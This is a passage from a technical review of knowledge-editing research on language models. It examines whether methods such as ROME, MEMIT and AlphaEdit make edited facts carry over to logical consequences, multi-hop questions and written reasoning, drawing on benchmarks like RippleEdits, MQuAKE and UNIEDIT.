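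AlphaEdit may have given the model a belief or only an association between the subject and the new object. Multiple-choice questions cannot distinguish the two, because either would favour the new object when it appears in a list. The true-or-false results on Llama (77% on CounterFact, 71% on zsRE, 66% on WikiCounterfact, 34% on MQuAKE) are too mixed to rule out either. Negated prompts separate the two explanations most clearly, and on three of four data sets the answers after "is not" are those an association would produce. Without the same test on unedited models, however, these answers do not rule out a belief.

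The edits may also have damaged much of the model at once, because Liu and colleagues and Gu and colleagues put a thousand or more edits into a single model. Yang and colleagues found that 1,000 successive edits with ROME or MEMIT reduced efficacy on Llama-3-8B to between 0% and 3.4%, even under the usual scoring. Liu's group protected earlier edits while adding new ones, and efficacy stayed high, so their models were not damaged that badly. Lesser damage could still have impaired how those models handle "not" or judge a statement, and it would not show up in answers to questions about the edited fact alone.

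## Do the facts that follow from an edit change with it?

Questions with new wording or answer formats still test the edited fact itself. In 2023, three groups of researchers published tests of the facts that follow from an edit, and each group chose rather different consequences to test.

### Six tests around one edit

Cohen and colleagues built the most varied of these tests, a benchmark called RippleEdits. The full ripple effect of an edit can be very large, so they test only facts within two steps of the edited subject or object. In their illustration, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They then apply six criteria:

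- logical generalization: being a sibling is mutual, so Prince must now be a sibling of Carminowe
- compositionality I: the professions of Prince's siblings must now include Carminowe's profession
- compositionality II: Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the siblings of that label's founder must now include Carminowe
- subject aliasing: Carminowe must also be a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, another name for the same man
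- preservation: Tyka Nelson, who was already a sibling, must remain one
- relation specificity: Prince's mother must stay the same.

Preservation and relation specificity test discriminant validity, because the answers should not change. The other four test whether answers change together with the edit.

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database of triplets. Cohen and colleagues used 54 relations and did much of the work by hand. For each relation, they listed the relations that depend on it and wrote a logical rule for deriving the new answers. A new mother, for example, can bring new siblings, aunts and uncles. They treated any relation missing from the list as unaffected and used it for questions about relation specificity. The answer key therefore depends on the researchers' judgement, which is not always consistent. One of their sample rules gives a person the same mother as a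 sibling, so Prince's mother would change after all.

The benchmark contains 4,000 edits (5,000 according to its abstract), each with about 19 to 27 test questions on average. The "recent" subset has 2,000 real facts that Wikidata's editors changed in the months after July 2022, too late for the older models to have learned them. The "random" subset has 1,000 false edits to entities, most of them obscure, from ten levels of popularity. The "popular" subset has 1,000 false edits to entities whose Wikipedia pages are among the most viewed.

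Before scoring, Cohen and colleagues discard cases in which a failure would be hard to interpret. They keep an edit only if the model gives the new object when asked for it directly, and a test question only if the model answered it correctly before the edit. If an edit gives someone a new mother, for instance, they check that the model can name that woman's children before they ask about the person's new siblings. With GPT-J, an open model from 2021, this filter left only about 800 of the 2,000 recent edits and a third of their test questions. Filtering makes a failure much less likely to mean that the model never knew the connecting fact, but keeping only successful edits creates a separate statistical problem.

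### Results from 2023

Cohen and colleagues edited four models, with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, using ROME, MEMIT and the older editor MEND. Each model generated up to 20 tokens, and an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in them. Average accuracy over the six criteria was between 38% and 66%. Efficacy was 100% because the filter had removed every edit that failed.

This average covers very different results. Accuracy on subject aliasing was at least 86.8% in every setting. On GPT-2 XL, the smallest of the four models, accuracy on logical generalization and the two kinds of compositionality was between 14% and 39%, depending on the editor. The alias questions test the edited fact using another name for its subject, so they belong with the rewordings. Among the other questions, most consequences of the edit did not change as they should have.

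The popularity of the edited entity made a large difference. With ROME on GPT-J, logical generalization was 53.8% for random entities and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that edits to popular entities are more severe because more facts depend on those entities. The filter may also contribute, since it kept 76% of GPT-J's test questions about popular entities but only 34% of those about random ones. The few questions a model can answer about an obscure entity may have answers that are easy to guess.

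Averaged over the subsets, in-context editing beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA. GPT-3, which could be edited only in context, averaged between 78% and 90%. These scores show that a language model can work out the answers to most of the questions from the new fact, so impossible questions can't be the main reason for the weight editors' low scores. The in-context scores aren't evidence about beliefs in the weights, however.

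Logical generalization was difficult even for in-context editing, and GPT-3 scored only 31% to 69%, lower than the much smaller LLaMA. In a sample of 100 such questions, GPT-3 declined to answer 49% and LLaMA 28%.

### What the wrong answers were

When a model answers a consequence question wrongly, it may have kept its old answer, or the edit may have displaced that answer without supplying the right one. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each combination of model and editing method. The table gives the percentages.

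| Model and method | Old answer | Declined to answer | Wrong object or unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ROME | 27 | 31 | 42 |
| GPT-2, in-context | 32 | 27 | 41 |
| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 24 | 40 | 36 |
| GPT-NeoX, in-context | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| LLaMA, ROME | 20.5 | 45 | 34.5 |
| LLaMA, in-context | 11 | 71 | 18 |

In at least 68% of the failures, then, the model no longer gave its old answer. If ROME had only tied a response to one wording, the model would have given its old answer in nearly all of them. The edit evidently affects answers to other questions about the subject but often doesn't produce the right ones, which is not what one would expect of a belief either.

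Damage to other facts about the subject fits these results better. On GPT-2, the three editors scored only 34% to 39% on relation specificity, although the model had answered all of those questions correctly before the edits and none of the answers should have changed.

The figure of 68% may be somewhat too high as a measure of failed consequences. Cohen and colleagues seem to have drawn the failures from all their test questions, and between a fifth and a third of these concern relation specificity. The old answer is correct for those questions, so a failure can never count as an old answer. Declining to answer is also not always clearly a mistake. Someone asked to imagine that Prince had a sibling called Nicholas Carminowe might reasonably say they don't know what Carminowe did for a living.

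### Longer chains and the portability score

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested models on multi-hop questions, which chain two to four facts. In one example, two edits change the creator of the film WALL-E from Andrew Stanton to James Watt and the headquarters of the University of Glasgow from Glasgow to Beijing. The question is "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" Before the edits, the answer is Emeryville, where Stanton's employer, Pixar, has its headquarters. After the edits, the answer is Beijing, and the model must connect the two edits using a fact it already has, that Watt's employer is the University of Glasgow.

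The main data set has 9,218 such chains with false edits, and the researchers used 3,000 of them. Another 1,868 chains use real changes between two copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023, such as the move from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak as British prime minister. Zhong and colleagues kept a chain only if GPT-J could recall each of its unedited facts separately. ChatGPT wrote three versions of every question, and a model got credit if it answered any of them correctly.

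Unedited GPT-J answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions. After editing with MEMIT, it recalled 96.2% of the new facts but answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions. With ROME, the figures were 88.3% and 7.4%.

GPT-J edited with MEMIT answered 7.0% of the questions, and the fair comparison is the unedited model's 40.5% rather than 100%. The edited model could recall every fact in 91.3% of the chains. If it had chained those facts as well as the unedited model chained the old ones, it would have answered about 37% of the questions (91.3% of 40.5%), so its actual score was roughly a fifth of what it could have been. With ROME, the score rose to 19.9% when the model could write out its reasoning first, which suggests that part of the problem was combining the facts.

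Yao, Wang and colleagues introduced the term "portability" in *Editing Large Language Models* (2023). They extended zsRE with three kinds of question. The first replaces the subject with an alias, the second reverses the relation by starting from the new object, and the third, called one-hop, requires one further fact. For example, if an edit changes the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the answer to "Which city did Watts Humphrey live in during his university studies?" should change from Dublin to Ann Arbor. GPT-4 wrote these questions and people checked them. The researchers dropped a question if the model didn't know the connecting fact, here the university's location.

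The table gives their results in percent for GPT-NeoX, the largest model they tested for portability. IKE is a form of in-context editing that adds worked examples to the prompt.

| Editor | Efficacy | Alias | Reversed relation | One further fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.3 | 44.6 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| MEMIT | 77.3 | 31.0 | 49.2 | 49.6 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 85.5 | 96.5 | 59.0 |

ROME scored about 48 points lower on one-hop portability than on efficacy. On GPT-J it again scored 51% on the one-hop questions, compared with 7.4% on Zhong and colleagues' multi-hop questions. The longer chains and multiple edits must explain some of this difference. The scoring may explain more, because zsRE scoring is often done token by token under teacher forcing, while Zhong and colleagues had the model generate its answer. Yao and colleagues give no one-hop scores for the unedited model, so it isn't clear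 how much of the 51% came from the edit.

The alias scores conflict with those from RippleEdits, where ROME and MEMIT did well. Cohen and colleagues asked about an alias only if the model had already answered the same question correctly with that alias. Yao and colleagues describe no such check, and an editor can hardly transfer a fact to "Prince Roger Nelson" if the model doesn't link that name to Prince.

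Later papers often combine such results into one number. On a data set of recent Wikidata facts, *EAMET* (2025) defines portability as the average over questions with aliases, questions that need reasoning, and questions about logically related facts. Such an average can hide a weak result on one kind of question. In the table, IKE would score about 80% if the three kinds counted equally, although it answers only 59% of the questions that require a further fact. Low portability scores are not usually due to low efficacy. *InComeS* (2025) again reports that ROME and ordinary finetuning do very well on the edited question but fall behind on portability. It attributes this gap to overfitting, in which an editor can make the new object extremely probable without making the fact usable.

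### How much the unedited model already gets right

When an edit corrects a real error, the model may already answer some questions about the consequences correctly. In HalluEditBench, Huang and colleagues used only facts that the model had got wrong, yet the unedited models still answered some multi-hop questions correctly. Most editing methods lowered these scores, although correcting the fact should have raised them, and only in-context editing improved them slightly. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized answers to some of the multi-hop questions. If so, a model can answer a consequence question correctly without being able to answer the recall question, and correcting its recall answer need not improve its answer about the consequence.

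*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a much larger comparison, with 311,000 entries from 25 subject areas. Each entry has one edit, one question whose answer should follow from it and one whose answer should stay the same. To write the dependent questions, Chen, Wang and colleagues start from the edited triplet, add neighbouring facts from Wikidata to form a chain, and have a language model turn the chain into a sentence to complete. A question may combine several difficulties, such as a reversed relation about a subject that appears only under an alias. The score also includes plain rewordings, so it mixes paraphrase with portability. All scores are percentages.

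| Editor | GPT-J, efficacy | GPT-J, dependent questions | Llama-3.1-8B, efficacy | Llama-3.1-8B, dependent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 35.3 | 33.0 | 43.7 | 51.8 |
| ROME | 99.0 | 45.3 | 75.8 | 51.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 43.9 | 84.1 | 55.1 |
| GRACE | 100.0 | 33.2 | 99.9 | 51.9 |
| Finetuning | 100.0 | 57.3 | 100.0 | 69.0 |
| IKE | 99.8 | 79.1 | 93.5 | 89.5 |
| SERAC | 99.2 | 81.3 | 99.0 | 83.7 |

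On Llama, AlphaEdit gains 40 points on the edited prompts. It scores above 50% on the dependent questions, but the unedited model scores only 3.3 points lower. ROME gains 32 points on the edited prompts and nothing on the dependent questions. GRACE is the clearest case of an edit that changes only the recalled answer. Its efficacy is almost perfect, but it has no effect elsewhere, which matches its failure on rewordings.

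IKE and SERAC do much better. SERAC keeps edits in a separate memory and sends questions that seem related to them to an additional model trained to answer in line with an edit. Neither method's success shows that the main model's weights store the new fact. SERAC also depends on training on similar tasks. When Chen and colleagues trained it on a single subject area, its score on dependent questions fell considerably.

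### Whether the old fact can still be deduced

The tests so far check for the new fact's consequences. Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025), in *ThinkEval*, ask whether the facts around an edit still imply the old one. In their main example, an edit changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. If the model still answers that Harry belongs to Gryffindor, and that Gryffindor is a house at Hogwarts, anyone can deduce that Harry attends Hogwarts, which is the answer the edit was meant to remove.

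To find such chains, the researchers have the unedited model reason step by step about Harry's school and split its reasoning into triplets. People then remove false triplets and add missing ones. The resulting benchmark, KnowGIC, has 1,406 chains of one to five questions. The researchers score each question by the probability $p$ that the model's response contains the original answer. For chain $i$ with $n_i$ questions, $R_i$ is the product of these probabilities before the edit and $R'_i$ the product afterwards. They call the overall score indirect fact recovery (IFR):

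$$\text{IFR} = \frac{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}\cdot\frac{R'_i}{R_i}}{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}}, \qquad R_i = \prod_{j=1}^{n_i} p_{ij}$$

Suppose that before the edit, the model always gave both original answers in a two-question chain. If it now gives the first answer in four out of five responses and the second every time, the chain's ratio is 0.8. A score of 0 means every chain is broken. The square root gives short chains more weight.

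For the Harry Potter example, Baser and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AlphaEdit. Efficacy was perfect, yet 80 of the 100 chains that led to Hogwarts still worked to some degree. They report an overall IFR of 0.78. That looks too high, because averaging their scores for each chain length with the formula's weights gives about 0.63. Either figure would mean that the edit left most of the route back to Hogwarts intact.

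The wider results cover three models and only about two dozen edited facts. On the same Llama model, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 0.96 and an IFR of 0.51, while ROME had an efficacy of 0.83 and an IFR of 0.13. A lower IFR is better, but ROME seems to have broken many chains by damaging facts that should have stayed. The preservation score measures how well the model retains facts about other subjects in the same network, such as Gryffindor belonging to Hogwarts. AlphaEdit scored 0.89 and ROME 0.69. The pattern was the same on Qwen2.5-7B, where AlphaEdit had an IFR of 0.50 and preservation of 0.87, and ROME had 0.33 and 0.67.

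To score well on both measures, an edit would have to change the links that start from Harry, such as his house, and keep the rest. None of the five editors in the study did this. But the edit doesn't specify that Harry has left Gryffindor, and a test of relation specificity might count the same change as damage. The chains also consist of separate questions, so a high IFR shows that the model's answers don't fit together but doesn't show that the model would infer "Hogwarts" from them. This is still informative for a test of belief, because a person who became convinced that Harry went to Ilvermorny might not know which other belief to give up, but would probably notice the conflict when asked about his house.

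Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, studied whether the spread of an edit depends on how general the edited knowledge is. They arranged facts from biology, economics, history and physics in hierarchies, one of which has "What is the DNA double helix?" at the top and the date of its discovery at the bottom. They applied AlphaEdit at each level to 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, using up to 10,000 training examples, and tested the edited models with direct, reversed and multi-hop questions. They conclude that edits tend to spread too far and change related facts that should have stayed the same.

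Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice results are weak evidence for this. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, and the plotted accuracies for the Llama models range from roughly 15% to 35%. The paper says that edits at the lowest level can become nearly perfect, but the accuracies plotted for that level stay below 25%. It also describes the unwanted spread as worse at the higher levels in one passage and at the lower levels in another. The study doesn't provide a usable portability gap because it has no separate efficacy score to compare with the multi-hop results. A smaller test with open-ended questions is easier to interpret. Among the failures after editing, 35% involved changes to related facts, 30% involved contradictions and 20% involved retained old knowledge. As in RippleEdits, keeping the old answer was not the most common failure.

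### Training a model to use the new fact

Recent methods try to close the gap by changing what they train the model on. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. It first has the model write out its reasoning for a question, replaces the final answer with the new one, and finetunes selected layers on the result. The model then answers the edited questions in its own words, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that reach the new fact and don't contradict it. The training includes no multi-hop questions.

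They made 1,000 successive edits to a single model and graded its freely written answers with GPT-4.1. The table shows their results on a version of Zhong and colleagues' data in which each chain contains one edit. The numbers in parentheses are what each method would score if the model used each successfully edited fact as well as the unedited model used the old one. Each is the method's efficacy multiplied by the unedited model's score. All figures are percentages. FT-M is a form of finetuning.

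| Method | Efficacy | Two-hop | Three-hop | Four-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, old answers | – | 69.1 | 36.2 | 85.4 |
| FT-M | 19.1 | 2.7 (13.2) | 3.8 (6.9) | 4.2 (16.3) |
| AlphaEdit | 20.4 | 13.9 (14.1) | 11.3 (7.4) | 9.5 (17.4) |
| EtCon | 54.1 | 24.2 (37.4) | 14.6 (19.6) | 33.3 (46.2) |

EtCon's two-hop score of 24.2% is about two-thirds of what one could expect given how many edits worked at all, and its score on longer chains is nearly three-quarters of the expected value. Under this realistic scoring, a large part of the shortfall comes from edits that fail even on the direct question. AlphaEdit's two-hop score matches the expected value almost exactly.

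This calculation is rough because it assumes that edits succeed equally often for easy and difficult chains, and that a model never reaches the new answer in some other way. The second assumption is wrong in some cases. Another method in the study, MMKE, had an efficacy of only 9.3% but an accuracy of 22.9% on four-hop questions, and AlphaEdit exceeds its expected score on three-hop questions. Some correct answers to consequence questions therefore don't depend on the recall answer, so a portability score can overstate how far an edit has spread as well as understate it.

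Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, train a model on the consequences of an edit. Suppose the new fact is that Robert Sterling runs McDonald's. Another language model, Gemini 3, writes a short story that explains the change. The model to be edited then supplies related facts it has already learned, such as the company's slogan, and turns them into questions like "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" One copy of the model answers these questions with the story in its prompt. A second copy, usually without the story, learns to match the first copy's probabilities for each token of the answer, so it has to store the information in its weights.

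Their data set, FictBio, consists of plausible changes, such as an invented person becoming the head of a company or a government official. The table gives percentage scores for Qwen3-32B when it answers without writing out its reasoning. This model is larger and newer than those in most editing studies. The last column covers questions that need two or three new facts.

| Method | Paraphrase score | Portability | Portability, several new facts |
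|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7 | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| MEMIT | 61.7 | 3.6 | 15.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 4.3 | 15.6 |
| Finetuning on direct questions | 100.0 | 86.5 | 36.5 |
| Story, direct questions only | 98.2 | 88.7 | 62.5 |
| Story, multi-hop questions | 99.4 | 93.8 | 71.9 |

Models edited with MEMIT and AlphaEdit answered more than 90% of the original edited questions correctly, but their portability scores were more than 85 points lower than their efficacy scores. Low portability is therefore not limited to the small models of 2023. Editing many facts at once may have contributed, since the paraphrase scores are also much lower than the ones these editors reach on zsRE.

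More surprisingly, a model finetuned only on differently worded direct questions already reached 86.5% portability, although Gao and colleagues stress the benefit of practising multi-step reasoning. Multi-hop training raised portability by only 5 points over the same procedure with direct questions, and by 9 points when a question needed several new facts. On FictBio, portability depends far more on whether new facts are added by overwriting selected weights or by ordinary training than on whether the training questions are direct or multi-hop. Earlier finetuning scored only 1.3% on Yao and colleagues' one-hop questions, but those researchers trained only selected layers of a much smaller model.

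Training on recall questions can thus change other answers too, at least for plausible updates. False edits seem to be harder. Gao and colleagues report that, on Zhong and colleagues' false edits, multi-hop training improved portability by about 90% on average over the best alternative, so training on direct questions alone changed far fewer of the answers that follow from an edit. The kind of consequence may also matter. A model has no information about an invented official beyond what training supplies, so a FictBio question must either lead to the new name or draw on the invented biography. The slogan question instead starts from the new name and leads to something the model had already learned.

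Gao and colleagues also rewrote the test questions in forms the training had not used, and portability stayed at 94.1%. This shows that the model had not merely memorized the wording of its training questions. But a new form of question can still ask about a connection the model has practised, so the result doesn't show that the model can work out consequences absent from its training.

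## Is a failed multi-step question a missing belief or a missing reasoning step?

A multi-hop question tests whether a model has the edited fact and can combine it with another, so a wrong answer is ambiguous. Suppose an edited model says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but can't name the country of the city where the tower stands. The edit may have changed only its answer to the recall question. But if the model also can't name the country of the city where the Colosseum stands, a question that involves no edited fact, it may have the new fact and lack the reasoning step.

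### How unedited models chain two facts

In most editing studies the model has to answer at once, so it must work out the intermediate fact without writing it down. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for signs of this hidden reasoning in three Llama 2 models, using 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The intermediate answer here, called the bridge entity, is Stevie Wonder.

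To test the first hop, they swapped the song for one by another singer and checked whether "Superstition" brought "Stevie Wonder" more strongly into the model's internal state. It did in about 70% of cases. To test the second, they strengthened that signal and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". That happened in about 60% of cases. Chance would give 50% on each test. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, against 25% by chance. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. Results varied widely by type of question, and for up to 23% of the types both effects appeared in more than 80% of cases.

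Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced where in the model each hop happens. Their example, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", leads through John Lennon to Yoko Ono. To find out what a vector encodes, they copied it into a second prompt that gets the model to describe it, and checked whether the description named Lennon or Ono. When Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, answers correctly, the process runs roughly like this:

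1. At the word "Imagine", the vector comes to encode Lennon, on average at layer 8.9.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last word of the prompt.
3. At the last word, the vector comes to encode Ono, on average at layer 13.5.

Biran and colleagues also collected questions that a model got wrong although it could answer both parts separately. In those cases the two names appeared later in Llama 3 8B, at layers 11.9 and 17.2. They suspected that the second hop then begins in layers that no longer hold the fact it needs. To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue. Across six models, this produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions. This estimate is generous because a question counted as a success if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has hundreds of pairs.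 Still, unedited models fail on some chains even when they can recall each fact separately.

Language models have more trouble combining newly learned facts than old ones. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, finetuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled the separate facts perfectly. They could usually name the city where Russ's spouse was born if they reasoned in writing first. Without written reasoning, their accuracy was no better than chance, even though their training had included two-hop questions and answers about 450 other couples.

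Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of the two-hop questions when only the first fact was invented and the second came from ordinary training. It recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so it would have answered about 65% of the questions if it had always combined the facts it recalled. This set-up closely resembles a portability test. A model can therefore learn new facts thoroughly and still answer only about 20% of the questions that depend on them.

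### Early edits, late lookups

The order of the two hops suggests why edits in particular might fail. ROME changes one matrix in an early layer, and the change takes effect when the vector for the edited subject passes through that matrix. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model might be asked which country the tower's city is in. The question names the tower, so the tower's vector passes through the edited matrix. The model arrives at Rome, then uses its older knowledge to answer Italy.

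Suppose the edit moves Rome to Spain, and the question asks for the country of the city where the Colosseum stands. Because the question doesn't name Rome, the model identifies Rome only after several layers, when processing may already have passed the edited matrix. If later layers still hold the original fact, the model will answer "Italy", even though it would answer "Spain" to a direct question about Rome.

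Early edits should therefore do worse as the second hop of a chain than as the first, and late edits should show the reverse. In RippleEdits, the edit is the first hop in compositionality I and the second hop in compositionality II. On GPT-2, ROME averaged 37.9% on compositionality I and 37.7% on compositionality II, which shows no sign of the predicted difference. This is a weak test, however, because the two criteria use different questions and Biran and colleagues did not measure where GPT-2 resolves each hop.

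In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared the two positions for ROME, which they applied at layer 5, and for WISE, an editor that adds new weights in a late layer. The table gives multi-hop scores in percent.

| Editor | Llama-3-8B, edit as first hop | Llama-3-8B, edit as second hop | Qwen2.5-7B, edit as first hop | Qwen2.5-7B, edit as second hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (early) | 16.7 | 7.8 | 10.6 | 8.3 |
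| WISE (late) | 49.9 | 67.4 | 8.3 | 33.6 |

The editors' opposite patterns are good evidence for the layer explanation, because both editors would do worse on questions with the edit in second place if those questions were simply harder. However, ROME's difference on Qwen is small, and the paper gives no margins of error. Qwen may show less of a difference because it reaches the bridge entity earlier, at layer 4.3 on average compared with 6.3 in Llama.

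Layer order can't be the main problem for ROME, though, because ROME fails on more than 80% of the questions even in the favourable position. Balesni and colleagues also tested layer order directly by training the first facts only into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts only into layers 12 to 24. Accuracy without written reasoning stayed near chance. They suspect a mismatch between the bridge entity's two roles. The model learns "Hay" as an output that follows "Russ" and as an input that leads to "Showing", and the internal vector that works for one role may not work for the other.

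CaKE is also the name of an editing method, which trains a model on small tasks that require the new fact. In one, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must give the page for a certain person's country of citizenship. These are the results in percent for Llama-3-8B on Zhong and colleagues' false edits:

| Method | Single facts in the chain | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
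| Unedited | 79.0 | 27.0 |
| ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 |
| MEMIT | 76.3 | 11.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1 | 10.1 |
| Finetuning | 66.0 | 27.6 |
| CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 |

The first row presumably refers to the original answers, since an unedited model could hardly give the new answers to 27% of the questions. ROME scores about 9 points lower than that row.

CaKE's score is more than twice the unedited model's, so the method may have improved the model's ability to chain facts as well as its knowledge. In Yao and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-70B, plain finetuning on the new facts, without CaKE's training tasks, also beat the unedited model, by 53.2% to 34.7%. Recently trained facts may be easier to retrieve than old ones, or the new answers may be easier to guess. Either way, multi-hop accuracy depends on more than whether the edit produced a belief.

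### Gradient similarity and the spread of an edit

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tried to predict which consequences of an edit will change. For each answer they computed a gradient, which gives, for every weight in the model, how much a small increase would raise or lower the probability of that answer. They then measured how closely the gradient for the edited fact $x$ points in the same direction as the gradient for a related fact $y$. With $q$ for the question, $a$ for the answer and $\theta$ for the weights:

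$$\text{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big)$$

For very small changes, a link between this number and the spread of an edit follows from calculus. If training moves the weights by a small step $\epsilon$ along the gradient for $x$, the probability of the answer for $y$ changes by

$$\Delta P(a_y\mid q_y)\approx \epsilon\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x)\cdot\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y),$$

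which is positive when the cosine is positive. ROME and MEMIT make larger changes and calculate them differently, so whether the link holds for them is an empirical question.

Qin and colleagues tested both editors on RippleEdits with GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. They measured success by how many of 50 sampled answers contained the right name, and by how much the right answer's probability rose. The highest correlation between success and gradient similarity was 0.85. The data formed two clusters, which the researchers think correspond to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between clusters can produce a high correlation even if gradient similarity predicts little within each one. They found no significant correlation for questions whose answers should stay the same.

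They also examined three kinds of failure, with an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria:

- Negation: as in Liu and colleagues' tests, the model gives the new object after "is not" as well. The gradients for the original and the negated sentence are very similar.
- Over-rippling: asked what language he speaks, the model answers "Syria". The similarity is higher for this answer than for the correct one, "Arabic".
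- Other languages: the edit often fails to appear in a second language, and the similarity is close to zero.

The paper's abstract associates all three failures with very low similarity, but this is wrong for negation, where high similarity accompanies the error. Gradient similarity seems to predict which answers will change together, whether or not logic requires them to, so it can't show whether a wrong answer about a consequence reflects a missing belief or a missing reasoning step. It does suggest that edits spread according to how the weights for different answers overlap, which would explain why the same edit can fail to update a consequence and also change an answer it should have left alone. Qin and colleagues claim only a correlation.

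### Letting the model reason in writing

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, can help separate the two explanations. Once the model has written "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", it can read the bridge entity, Rome, from its own text instead of carrying it through its layers. If only the reasoning step was missing, accuracy should rise.

In Balesni and colleagues' experiment with invented couples, accuracy rose sharply when models wrote out their reasoning. Gao and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested Qwen3-32B on plausible updates. After the model was trained on stories and multi-hop questions, written reasoning raised its score on questions that needed several new facts from 71.9% to 99.0%. The models had learned the facts, and some of their failures came from difficulty combining them without writing out the steps.

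The results were very different with Zhong and colleagues' false edits. Gao and colleagues had removed questions that the unedited model couldn't answer from its original knowledge, so the edited models probably didn't fail because they couldn't chain such facts at all. All figures are percentages, and the last three methods are the training methods described earlier, whose training targets contained only final answers.

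| Method | Efficacy, immediate answer | Efficacy, written reasoning | Portability, immediate answer | Portability, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 78.0 | 24.7 | 11.7 | 7.4 |
| MEMIT | 93.2 | 28.9 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.6 | 35.5 | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Finetuning on direct questions | 100.0 | 99.3 | 23.7 | 27.1 |
| Story, direct questions only | 99.8 | 75.5 | 36.0 | 41.8 |
| Story, multi-hop questions | 98.6 | 72.3 | 89.0 | 43.6 |

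Written reasoning didn't help the three locate-and-edit methods. It removed most of their success on the edited question itself, so the new fact was often unavailable for later reasoning steps. In Zhong and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, by contrast, written reasoning raised ROME's multi-hop score.

Gao and colleagues attribute the harm to implausible edits, which conflict with what the model learned before. In one example, a model trained by their own method first recalled that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, then labelled this "fictional" in its reasoning and returned to the original fact. But implausibility can't be the whole explanation for the locate-and-edit methods, because their efficacy with written reasoning was even lower on the plausible updates (5.3% for ROME, 9.6% for MEMIT and 17.5% for AlphaEdit).

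Finetuning on direct questions is the most revealing case. The model gave the new fact 99.3% of the time with written reasoning, but correctly answered only 27.1% of the questions that depended on it. Damage to the connecting facts may explain part of this gap, since accuracy on questions about neighbouring facts fell from 96.5% before the edits to 68.9%. But even if every chain needed three such facts, the maximum possible here, and each was available 68.9% of the time, the model should still have answered about a third of the questions correctly. So the model could often give the new fact when asked for it, and could reason in writing, but didn't use the fact to answer other questions that depended on it, as one would expect if it could recall the fact without believing it.

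The last row shows that training can also make a model's use of a fact depend on the answer format. Portability fell from 89.0% to 43.6% when the model reasoned in writing, but was 83.0% when the training targets also included written reasoning. If an evaluation had used only one of the two answer formats, its conclusion about the training method would have depended heavily on which one.

### Answers that skip the edited fact

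A model may also answer a multi-hop question without using the intermediate fact. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has learned to associate the next Olympic Games with Asia. If an edit changes the host country from Japan to France, the model could have the new fact and still answer "Asia" when asked for the continent, because it doesn't use the host country to reach its answer.

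Such shortcuts are plausible for many test questions. Ju and colleagues searched Wikipedia for the first and last entity of 3,000 chains from Zhong and colleagues' data and found that more than two-thirds of the pairs occurred together at least once. "Twitter" and "United States of America" occurred together about 35,000 times, so a model could guess the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive without identifying that person.

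After editing GPT-J and Llama 2 7B with three editors, Ju and colleagues attributed failures to shortcuts in 15% to 24% of cases. When they switched off neurons linked to the shortcuts, these failures became less common. The estimate is consistent with results on RippleEdits. A shortcut should produce the old answer, but at most a third of the failures there did, so most of them need another explanation.

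Ju and colleagues also conclude that written reasoning relies less on shortcuts, because it activates more of the neurons that the single-fact questions activate. But the difference is small. At their main setting, the overlap was 2.9% to 3.4% without written reasoning and 3.5% to 3.6% with it.

The usual filter requires only that the model answer correctly before the edit, so it also keeps questions that the model answers by a shortcut. Biran and colleagues therefore removed any question that the model still answered correctly after they deleted part of the chain. For example, a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may not need to identify the song's performer to answer the full question.

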